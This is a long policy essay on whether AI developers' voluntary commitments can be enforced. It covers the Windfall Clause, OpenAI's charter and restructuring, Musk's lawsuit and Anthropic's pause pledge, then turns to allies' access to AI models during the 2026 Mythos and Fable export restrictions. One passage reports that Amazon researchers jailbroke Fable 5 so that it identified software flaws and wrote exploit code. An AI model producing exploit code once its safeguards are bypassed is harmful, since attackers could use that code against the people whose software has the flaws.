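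"The Windfall Clause" estimates the cost of signing a pledge to share extreme profits for a company that in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. After discounting for the delay and the low probability, signing would cost about $650 million, some 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The cost rises quickly as such profits become nearer and more likely. By the same method, signing would cost about $340 billion for a company with a 20 per cent chance of owing the same annual amount starting in ten years. Its directors would have much less reason to sign and would find it much harder to defend the decision to shareholders. No major AI developer is known to have signed.

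If a company did sign a sharing pledge, shareholders would probably have only three years to challenge it. Delaware courts have held that later payments under a contract do not restart that period. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Mueller and Harack, 2021) found that companies in its model rarely wanted to withdraw, even after learning one another's capabilities. That is encouraging, but a company that learns it is ahead still has reasons to keep its allies happy, and it may have fewer once it has won.

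Some critics would rather tax the profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in an earlier, shorter paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, conceded that taxation might be better overall. But a company can sign a contract without waiting for a political majority, and the money can go to people in other countries, whereas taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* raises the concern that the clause would mainly strengthen the company's managers. If they can influence where the donations go, money that would have gone to many shareholders could add to the power of a few executives.

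### What a court could order

The main objection to the Windfall Clause concerns legal remedies. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, which Bridge (2022) wrote as a law student, examines what an English court could do for the distributor. If the company had already earned the profits and refused to hand over the money, the distributor would have a fairly simple claim. The difficulty arises if the company finds a way out before the profits arrive. A company that owes $209 billion can also afford to spend a great deal on lawyers.

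A company that has signed the clause might sell its most promising AI unit to a buyer that has not. The distributor would have to prove what it had lost, and English courts ignore a lost chance that was no more than "remote speculation". A judge might well see the claim that one business unit will soon earn over 1 per cent of world output as such speculation. To prove that claim, the distributor would need technical records that the company controls.

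The distributor would prefer specific performance, a court order to carry out the contract. Courts tend to refuse such an order when money would be an adequate remedy. They also refuse when the claimant gave nothing in return for the promise, or when the order would force the company to break a contract with a good-faith buyer. A company that breaks its promise by selling to such a buyer could therefore prevent the court from enforcing it.

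Suppose the company expects to owe $209 billion if it keeps its word, and thinks that if it breaks the contract, it has a 30 per cent chance of losing in court and having to pay in full. Breaking the contract would then cost it about $63 billion on average, plus legal fees. Lawyers call this an efficient breach, because breaking the contract is cheaper than performing it. Bridge acknowledges that the calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation and its relations with staff and governments, and the possibility that its managers want to keep the promise.

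O'Keefe and colleagues had anticipated the sale. The proceeds would count as profit, so a sale at full value would trigger the clause, and a sale at a lower price would cheat the company's shareholders. The clause would also count the profits of subsidiaries, so that the company couldn't hide money in them. Bridge thinks a sale could still happen. A more patient buyer, such as a government, might offer a lump sum that the company's managers would rather take than wait for future profits. Or the buyer could pay in its own shares and have them passed straight to the company's shareholders, who would keep the benefit of the technology without the duty to share it.

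Bridge suggests several fixes. The distributor should give the company something in return, so that the promise is not a pure gift. A panel of experts could estimate the lost profits instead of a judge, though the company would want sceptics on it. The contract could also state that both sides consider enormous profits realistic. Bridge thinks an English court would probably strike out this term as a penalty, because it could make the company pay billions for profits that never came.

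Paying in shares looks more promising than pledging future profits. English courts regard some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to hand those over. *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms* adds that managers would owe the recipients the same duties they owe other shareholders. A charity that already holds its shares does not need to prove what the company will earn in ten years. If managers sell the company's best unit too cheaply, the other shareholders also lose money and have their own reason to sue.

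Bridge examined only English law, though he expects similar problems in other countries whose law derives from it. American courts may be more willing to enforce these pledges. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a widely used summary of American contract law under which a promise to a charity can bind the donor even if nobody has yet relied on it. But New York and California require someone to have acted in reliance on the promise, for example by setting up the distributor.

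### OpenAI's Charter and profit cap

OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in 2015, said in its 2018 Charter that it was worried the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. It pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The two would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

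If OpenAI kept this promise, companies would have one less reason to race, because the leader would gain a helper instead of a competitor. But outsiders could enforce almost none of it, because OpenAI decides whether a rival is close to AGI, has the right values and is careful enough. If Anthropic announced that it was two years from AGI, OpenAI could reply that it doubted the estimate or was closer itself, and Anthropic has no contract that would let it object. An agreement between two leading companies to stop competing might also break antitrust law, which gives OpenAI a respectable reason to hesitate.

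In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise money for computing and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap resembled a Windfall Clause, except that it took effect once investors reached their limit, regardless of the size of the world economy. It was part of the company's own rules, so OpenAI and its investors could renegotiate it.

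OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the for-profit arm and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. In November 2023 it did so, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main source of computing power. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The board had a clear legal right to dismiss him, but the staff and Microsoft could make using that right too damaging to the company.

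### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would have received shares but given up control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, could have gone to court to stop the change. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring that October.

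The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider its mission and not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI also has to notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance. These duties are firmer than the Charter's because public officials negotiated them and can go to court to enforce them. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at first, so they would often be supervising their own decisions.

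OpenAI's restructuring abolished the profit cap and gave its nonprofit foundation about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, with returns capped at 100 times their investment. They would have received the first $1 trillion the company paid out, and the foundation would have received the rest. If the company paid out $500 billion, the foundation would get nothing under the cap and $130 billion from its shares. If the company paid out $2 trillion, the foundation would get $1 trillion under the cap but $520 billion from its shares.

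In this example, the shares are worth more to the nonprofit until total payments reach about $1.35 trillion. The real terms were more complicated, since later investors had lower caps and the nonprofit also has a right to extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. But the change seems to have given the nonprofit, as the public's representative, more from ordinary success and less in the extreme case for which OpenAI had designed the cap. The nonprofit does have the advantage of already owning its shares.

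### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had given it $38 million, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, saying they "stole a charity". By then he had founded a competitor, xAI. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to return more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the restructuring.

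On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland, California, decided after about 90 minutes that Musk had sued too late, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The jury found that he had known as early as 2021 about the conduct he complained of. Musk said he would appeal.

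The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had made Musk an enforceable promise or broken one. He might have lost on that question too. OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had not committed to remain a nonprofit in return for his donations, and that he had also pushed for a for-profit company to compete with Google. A written agreement stating what OpenAI would do with the money, and what would happen if it did something else, would have left less room for dispute.

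A company can depart from a founding promise so gradually that it is hard to know when to sue. If Musk had sued OpenAI in 2019, the company could have pointed to its profit cap and the nonprofit's control and said that nothing had gone wrong. According to SFist, Musk told the court that thinking someone might steal your car is not the same as someone stealing it. By the time the change was unmistakable, the jury thought he had waited too long. The distributor in a Windfall Clause could have the same problem, because a judge may dismiss its losses as speculative if it sues before the profits arrive.

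The attorneys general achieved more than Musk did, and without a trial. They could act without having given OpenAI money, and they did so before the restructuring was complete. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* suggests that the judge was reluctant to undo what they had negotiated. But OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, and an attorney general answers to the people of one state, so most people have no official who can sue on their behalf.

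### Anthropic's trust and its pledge to pause

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, created a Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose some of its directors. The trustees own no Anthropic shares and are supposed to protect the company's public purpose. Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, they would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the board as the company reached certain dates and funding milestones. The company, or groups of shareholders who had held enough shares for long enough, could sue to enforce the trust's terms. A large enough majority of shareholders could change those terms without the trustees' consent.

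Like the OpenAI Foundation, the trust chooses directors. The foundation owns a large part of OpenAI, whereas the trustees have no financial stake. The trustees are therefore less tempted by profit, but they have less money to fight a dispute. Neither arrangement gives rivals or members of the public the right to sue.

Choosing directors is also different from holding a company to a particular promise. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust, and in February 2026 it adopted a new version without that promise. Semafor reported the same month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest safeguards would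 set the pace.

The new policy offers some reassurance, because the world has most to fear from a developer that is far ahead, and Anthropic left room for a pause in that case. But Anthropic itself would judge whether its lead was significant, and a company can nearly always find a competitor that seems close. It delayed a training run in November 2026, though it had no duty to. The main lesson of February is that the original pledge did not hold once keeping it began to look disadvantageous, which is when others would have needed to rely on it.

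### Evaluators and the White House accord

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, whether or not its rivals did the same. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. An evaluator inside a company could notice a broken promise much sooner than someone reading the company's reports. But the evaluator would need access to unreleased models, freedom to publish without the company's approval, and some protection against losing access after a critical report.

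It is unclear how far either company had carried out the pledge by the end of the year. In October, METR and Redwood still had not verified OpenAI's repairs to its safeguards. There was also no obvious penalty for breaking the pledge. If a company asked its evaluators to leave, they could tell the public, but they would have no evident right to return.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and set up a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He promised to name someone to oversee it. An overseer could embarrass a company or recommend that the government buy from someone else, which might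 matter more to a large supplier than a small fine. That pressure would depend on the president's interest in applying it, and the president could also use it for purposes unrelated to the accord.

Some laws apply to voluntary promises. American regulators can act against a company that deceives its customers, and investors can sue one that misleads them. A developer that claimed to have evaluators inside when it had none would risk legal action. But these laws mostly punish lying, so they usually don't apply to a company that openly announces a change of policy, as Anthropic did in February.

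### Patents that companies gave away

Some promises are much harder to take back. Volvo's promise to let other manufacturers use its patented seat belt, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast with the secret forceps, may have been one. Any manufacturer that designed its cars around the belt could have argued in court that it had relied on Volvo's permission. Pfizer and BioNTech did not claim such reliance in their dispute with Moderna. The patent had also made the design public, and Volvo's promise only had to last until the patent expired, within about twenty years. Nobody seems to have tested whether Volvo could have withdrawn its permission before then.

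A patent owner can remove doubt about whether it will enforce the patent later. American law lets the owner dedicate a patent to the public, which leaves no right to enforce. In 2014 Tesla, Musk's car company, announced that it would not sue people who used its electric-car patents in good faith. Tesla later described this pledge as irrevocable and binding on its successors, though the pledge does not protect a company that asserts its own patents against Tesla. Users do not have to sue anyone to rely on the pledge, because they can raise it as a defence if Tesla sues them.

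Publishing an AI model's weights is hard to reverse because people all over the world can keep copies. But it does not oblige the developer to publish its next model, which may give it a decisive lead. A promise not to enforce patents would help an AI company's rivals less than published weights would. Like the manufacturers that wanted to copy Moderna's vaccine, the rivals would still lack the unpublished know-how, and many would also lack the computing power.

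| Promise | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | What triggers the duty | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, if signed | The distributor | Both parties together | Profits above 0.1% of world output | Damages, or possibly an order to perform |
| OpenAI's Charter clause | Probably nobody outside OpenAI | OpenAI | A careful rival nears AGI, in OpenAI's judgment | Criticism |
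| Terms of OpenAI's restructuring | The foundation and two attorneys general | OpenAI, after notifying the attorneys general of major changes | Mostly in force already | New directors, or court action |
| Anthropic's trust | Anthropic and some groups of shareholders | A large majority of shareholders, among others | Dates and funding milestones | Court action |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023–26 | Probably nobody outside Anthropic | The board | Safeguards fall behind | Criticism |
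| Embedded evaluators | Probably nobody outside each company | Each company | The company's own announcement | Criticism, including from the evaluators |
| White House accord | No court | The signatories | Signature | Political pressure |
| Irrevocable patent pledge | Any user, as a defence | Nobody, within its terms | Use of the patent | The owner loses its lawsuit |

### The case for revisable pledges

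Companies may reasonably want to revise their pledges. In 2018 OpenAI could not have known how much computing power its research would need or how it would pay for that power. A company that had permanently committed to staying a nonprofit might have kept its word and dropped out of the field, leaving the lead to a developer that had promised nothing. Safety research also changes quickly, so a rule requiring a particular test could keep a developer using that test after it had stopped measuring anything useful. A company might also irrevocably promise to publish a model and then find that it could help people make weapons.

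Competition also discourages companies from making unconditional pledges. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust one another and all stand to gain from cooperating, or to lose if nobody does. They add that cooperation is also more likely if a company risks little by going first and others gain little by taking advantage of it. A company that promises unconditionally to pause risks a lot and gives its rivals a lot to gain, because they can overtake it. If companies could make only irrevocable pledges, most would probably make none.

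A company is most likely to want to revise a pledge when it has much to gain from doing so, and by then the people it made the pledge to may have no way to object. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) offers a possible compromise. In its model, two teams race to build a powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. Before they start, they may agree to be careful. A team that declines faces no penalty for taking risks, but one that agrees and then cheats is slowed down as a punishment.

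If neglecting safety makes a team one and a half times as fast, the model finds that both teams are better off being careful when neglect brings more than about a 33 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out the winner's gains. But left to themselves, they tend to be careful only when that chance exceeds about 78 per cent. Between those levels, a pledge with a penalty for breaking it can make the teams safer. Below 33 per cent, punishing every team that takes risks would do harm by slowing useful work, whereas a voluntary pledge leaves teams free to decline. The 33 per cent threshold is too high for real AI policy, because the model counts only the winner's losses and a serious accident would hurt other people too.

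Han and colleagues assume that someone can detect cheating and is strong enough to punish it, but there may be no one who can do this when a company has a decisive lead. Their result still suggests that a company could be free to refuse a pledge but not to drop one at will after making it. It could promise to pause only if named competitors did the same, and agree to give a year's notice before withdrawing. If Anthropic had owed such notice under a contract that an outside body could enforce, its pledge to pause would have lasted until February 2027, giving other developers and governments a year to respond.

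## Promises of continued access for allies

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest AI models from all foreign nationals, including people in allied countries. Earlier, America's allies had reason to fear being cut off from its atomic research, reactor fuel and satellite navigation.

### How dependence grows

Suppose an ally can run its own system for 10 a year or use the leader's for 4, which saves it 6. At first it does not use the leader's system for much, and a cut-off would cost it 10. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a cut-off each year, the ally loses 1 a year on average, which is less than it saves. Ten years later its banks, hospitals and armed forces all use the system, and a cut-off would cost 100. The chance is still one in ten, but the average loss is now 10 a year, more than the ally saves. It should start building its own system,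 even though the leader has never cut it off.

The leader would often prefer that an ally not develop the technology itself, because the leader would lose a customer and some influence over how the ally uses the technology, and would have one more holder to worry about. It would therefore gain from a credible promise of continued access. But whoever makes the promise rarely controls everyone who could break it, as with Reagan's offer to share missile defence and the Serum Institute's contract with COVAX. The leader may also run short of what it supplies, or find an unexpected danger in it.

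### Britain loses access to atomic research

In the summer of 1941 a British committee reported that a uranium bomb was feasible, which helped persuade the American government to take the idea seriously. Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that autumn, but the British thought they were ahead and responded coolly. By the end of 1942 the American project was much larger than the British one. In January 1943, when Britain had little left to bargain with, the American project's managers stopped sharing most of what they learned with the British.

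Britain regained access through the Quebec Agreement, which Churchill and Roosevelt signed in August 1943. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against other countries or share information about it with them without each other's consent. Churchill let the president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. British scientists then moved to Los Alamos and other American sites, and Britain left the Americans to build the bombs and large plants.

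In November 1945 Truman, the new British prime minister Clement Attlee, and Canada's prime minister signed a note calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. When Attlee asked for help building atomic plants in Britain, Truman replied that the note did not oblige him to give it. In August 1946 the McMahon Act ended most exchanges of atomic information. Roosevelt had kept the Quebec Agreement secret, so most members of Congress did not know that Britain had a claim. Churchill later said that Senator Brien McMahon had told him there would have been no act if Congress had seen the agreement.

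In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. A few months earlier, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin had told colleagues that he did not want any successor to be talked to by an American Secretary of State as he had just been. British scientists had learned a great deal at Los Alamos, so the loss of access slowed them but did not stop them. Britain exploded its first bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952.

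Britain had uranium that the Americans needed. The two governments shared the supply from the Belgian Congo, and Britain could not yet use all of its half. In January 1948 Britain let the United States have more of this uranium and gave up its right to be consulted before the Americans used the bomb. In return it got information on a limited list of topics, which was of little help to its weapons programme.

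In 1957 Britain tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The next year the US Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to let the government share weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own. Only Britain qualified, and it signed a new agreement with the United States in July 1958. It therefore got American designs only after showing that it could build a hydrogen bomb without them. Sputnik probably mattered as much as British progress in Congress's decision, because it made Congress want stronger allies.

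### The uranium plants fill up

Most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium, which has more of the easily split isotope than natural uranium does. In the early 1970s the American government did nearly all the enrichment for countries outside the communist bloc, and American companies had sold reactors abroad on the understanding that fuel would be available. In the summer of 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped accepting new orders because existing ones would use everything its three plants could produce. It also told some foreign customers who had already signed contracts that their supply was conditional.

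The commission had run out of capacity and had no dispute with these customers. The administration wanted private companies to build the next plant, but they were slow to do so. The motive made little difference to a utility in West Germany or Japan that needed fuel for the next thirty years.

European governments had begun to develop their own enrichment before the closure. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop enrichment by centrifuge through a company called Urenco, and France organised a separate group, Eurodif, in 1973. The closure brought the new plants customers and weakened the argument for waiting. Eurodif's large plant in southern France began production in 1979. By the 2010s the only large commercial enrichment plant operating in the United States belonged to Urenco.

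The United States also lost some of its power to stop the spread of weapons. In 1978 Congress required foreign customers to accept stricter conditions on American fuel, but by then they could threaten to buy elsewhere. New plants also gave thieves more places to steal from. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, started working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in 1972 and took centrifuge designs home in 1975. The closure did not cause this theft, since he was already working there, but a country that drives its allies to build sensitive plants has to rely on their security as well as its own.

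### GPS and Galileo

The American armed forces built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for themselves. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. President Reagan then announced that civilians everywhere could use GPS free of charge once it was ready, so that airliners could avoid such mistakes.

From 1990 the US Air Force made the civilian GPS signal less accurate to stop enemies from using it to aim weapons. Receivers could be off by about 100 metres. Civilian users got around this with ground stations at known positions, which measured the error and broadcast a correction. Another government agency, the US Coast Guard, ran some of these stations.

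President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and typical errors fell to 10 to 20 metres. By then the United States had shown that it could deny GPS to an enemy in one region without degrading it worldwide. But a later president could have reversed the decision, and European governments were already planning a civilian system, Galileo. Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, wrote to NATO's defence ministers in December 2001 to object. Galileo would have used frequencies close to a new American military signal, so the United States could not have jammed Galileo without harming its own signal. In 2004 the Europeans agreed to change Galileo's signal.

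In 2007 the American government announced that it would buy its next generation of GPS satellites without the ability to degrade the civilian signal. This was a stronger commitment than Clinton's order, because reversing it would mean replacing satellites. It came too late to change European plans. Galileo cost many billions of euros and began limited service in 2016, sixteen years after the United States stopped degrading the signal, which had helped to justify the project. The money was not wasted, since most phones now use both systems, and they kept working with GPS when Galileo failed for nearly a week in July 2019.

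Britain helped pay for Galileo but lost access to its encrypted service for governments when it left the European Union. It then looked into building its own system but gave up because of the expense.

### Mythos and Fable, April to June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws. The company considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The White House opposed a plan to add about 70 more, partly over security concerns, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials also feared Anthropic was short of computing power and that extra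 users would limit the government's own access. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If officials did fear a shortage, they reasoned much as the supplier did in 1974, when it also put its existing commitments ahead of new customers.

Australia signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April covering safety research, energy and skills (Australian Government 2026). The memorandum was "not intended to have legal effect" and did not commit either side to future arrangements. In early June, Anthropic extended access to Mythos Preview, an early version of its Mythos AI, to organisations in 15 more countries. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reports that Australia's signals intelligence agency welcomed the country's inclusion. France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, NATO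 and the EU's cybersecurity agency were reportedly also to get access.

On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models built on the same system. It offered Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests, and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners, with fewer safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic would need a licence to give either model to any foreign person, wherever they were. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

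The letter arrived at 5.21 pm and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Information Age reported that Australia had lost its access after two weeks. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company's other models were unaffected, so Australia may have kept the Preview version it had been given.

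#### The government's reasons and Anthropic's

The letter cited laws restricting exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence services in China or Russia might misuse such models. The administration also said that Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

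Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) agrees that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. But when Anthropic tested older and weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. One of the models tested was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. If that is right, the ban denied China very little that it did not already have.

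Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and it later trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government therefore got a real improvement, though the filter also blocked more harmless requests. Nationality was still a poor basis for the ban, because an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The government may have relied on export law because it was the quickest power it had, but this made allied defenders wait for a licence as if they were a threat.

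#### Partial release, then full release

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and institutions regained access to the model, and the exemption also covered their foreign employees (Mayer Brown, 2026). Allied governments and companies abroad were not on the list. Lutnick wrote, "I reserve the right to reevaluate," and he could change the list at any time.

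He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releasing future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. An ally could therefore lose access because of a dispute it had no part in.

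### What the allies did next

The European Commission first responded that American controls should not discriminate (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". The EU's cybersecurity agency had been invited to use Mythos, but on 1 July the Commission said the invitation had still not led to "effective access" (MLex, 2026, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*). Lifting the ban had only restored the agency's chance to negotiate.

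Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model, in the meantime. This was a limited safeguard, because OpenAI had just restricted its newest model, GPT-5.6, to a few vetted partners at the American government's request. Buying from two American companies protects a country if one of them fails, but the American government can still block access to both.

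On 7 July the European Commission published an action plan on AI and cybersecurity. The plan consists mostly of recommendations, according to *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* reports that the Commission acknowledged in the plan that companies outside Europe develop most of the strongest models and that access to them often depends on opaque decisions.

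On 30 July the EU invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres where Europeans could train and run advanced models. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) puts public funding at up to €10 billion and expected private investment at €20 billion or more. Shelton's *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own* (2026) describes the aim as independence from non-European governments. The June ban made the plan easier to defend but did not cause it, just as the 1974 closure did not create Urenco; the Commission had announced the idea in early 2025. The gigafactories will only partly reduce dependence, because they will probably run on American-designed chips and will not supply the know-how to build a model like Mythos.

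In Australia, the calls for home-grown AI came mainly from professional bodies and universities. Prins Ralston, the interim head of the Australian Computer Society, wanted stronger skills and capability at home but expected the country to keep using foreign systems. Phil Laufenberg of La Trobe University said that any process relying on a model that can be withdrawn could break without warning.

The United Arab Emirates, which is building a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi with the United States, asked for a say in setting controls. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should take part "rather than having something that gets imposed". This may be the most realistic request for a country that can't soon build its own leading models.

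*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European members of NATO pressed for access before the alliance's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, though the official agenda barely mentioned the issue. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that NATO had to adapt because adversaries could use the same capabilities. Allies that defend connected networks have a practical reason to share such tools, since an attacker can enter through the weakest network.

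Britain had been among the few countries with early access, but in late September the White House asked American developers to stop giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangers. The White House argued that the United States should test American models first. Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. Washington reversed the decision by 12 October, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). The two reversals within four months make it hard for an ally to treat what happened in June as a single mistake.

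#### What the supplier lost

The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, and no one has shown that they let a serious attack succeed. The harm to the United States was mainly a loss of trust. As Kerry (2026) points out in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, the same administration was trying to persuade the world to buy American AI. Erratic decisions about access make that harder when China offers cheap and capable models, as Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would share in a crisis.

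The allies kept cooperating with the United States. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supplies that AI needs, in the same month as the ban. In November ten countries, including Australia, Britain and the Emirates, signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration. According to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), they agreed to protect sensitive technology from theft and hostile buyers. That agreement does not oblige the United States to keep supplying the technology to them. A. J. Bhadelia, an executive at the AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

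### Remedies, and what they cost the supplier

An ally can ask for several kinds of protection. Each makes withdrawal less harmful or less likely but also reduces the supplier's ability to respond to a danger.

| Remedy | What the ally has after a withdrawal | What the supplier gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy | A working system that slowly goes out of date | The power to recall or monitor it |
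| Treaty guarantee | A legal claim and a public grievance | Freedom to act without breaking its word |
| Notice period | Time to change supplier | Speed in an emergency |
| Several suppliers | Service from the others | The power to cut off a user alone |
| Mutual dependence | Something to withhold in return | Some control over its own policy |

**Local copies** protect best against a sudden cut-off. Britain's nuclear force is a partial example. Britain builds its own warheads and submarines but draws its Trident missiles from a stock shared with the United States, which maintains them. If the Americans withdrew, Britain would still have the missiles on its submarines for some time. An AI developer could let an ally run a model in its own data centre, but this would give thieves another place to copy the weights. It would also make the model harder to fix. Anthropic installed a better filter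 after a jailbreak was found in Fable 5, but a developer could do this to an ally's copy only if the ally cooperated. A lock that needed regular permission from the developer would reduce this risk, but it would also let the developer cut off access again.

If Roosevelt had put his promise in a treaty, Congress would at least have known about it in 1946. The treaty would not have bound Congress completely, because under American law a later statute can override an earlier treaty. Governments also tend to insist on an exception for national security, and national security was the reason Lutnick gave in June. A narrower promise might be worth more. The United States could agree to restrict trusted allies only on grounds that would also justify restricting Americans. American companies would then have a reason to oppose a careless ban. They had such a reason in June, because Anthropic had to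 shut everyone out. The government restored American companies' access first, and allies had to wait for the next letter.

Such a rule would be safer for the supplier if the supplier could rely on its allies' security checks. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that the United States and the EU have already committed to seeking an agreement to recognise each other's cybersecurity standards. It describes this commitment as part of a foundation for talks on access to frontier models.

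A supplier that has a shortage or changes its policy loses little by giving an ally notice before cutting it off. Suppose the ally needs 90 days to change supplier and loses 1 unit a day without service. A supplier that wants the capacity for itself might gain 0.2 units a day by cutting the ally off at once. Waiting 90 days would lose the supplier 18 units and save the ally 90, so the ally could pay it to wait. But if a newly found flaw let attackers do 5 units of damage a day, 90 days' notice would allow 450 units of damage, and the ally might be among the victims. A sensible agreement would therefore require long notice for ordinary reasons and allow immediate suspension in an emergency, with a quick review by someone other than the official who ordered it. The 1974 closure would have fallen under the ordinary rule. Lutnick would surely have called his order an emergency measure, so the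 ally's protection would have depended on the review.

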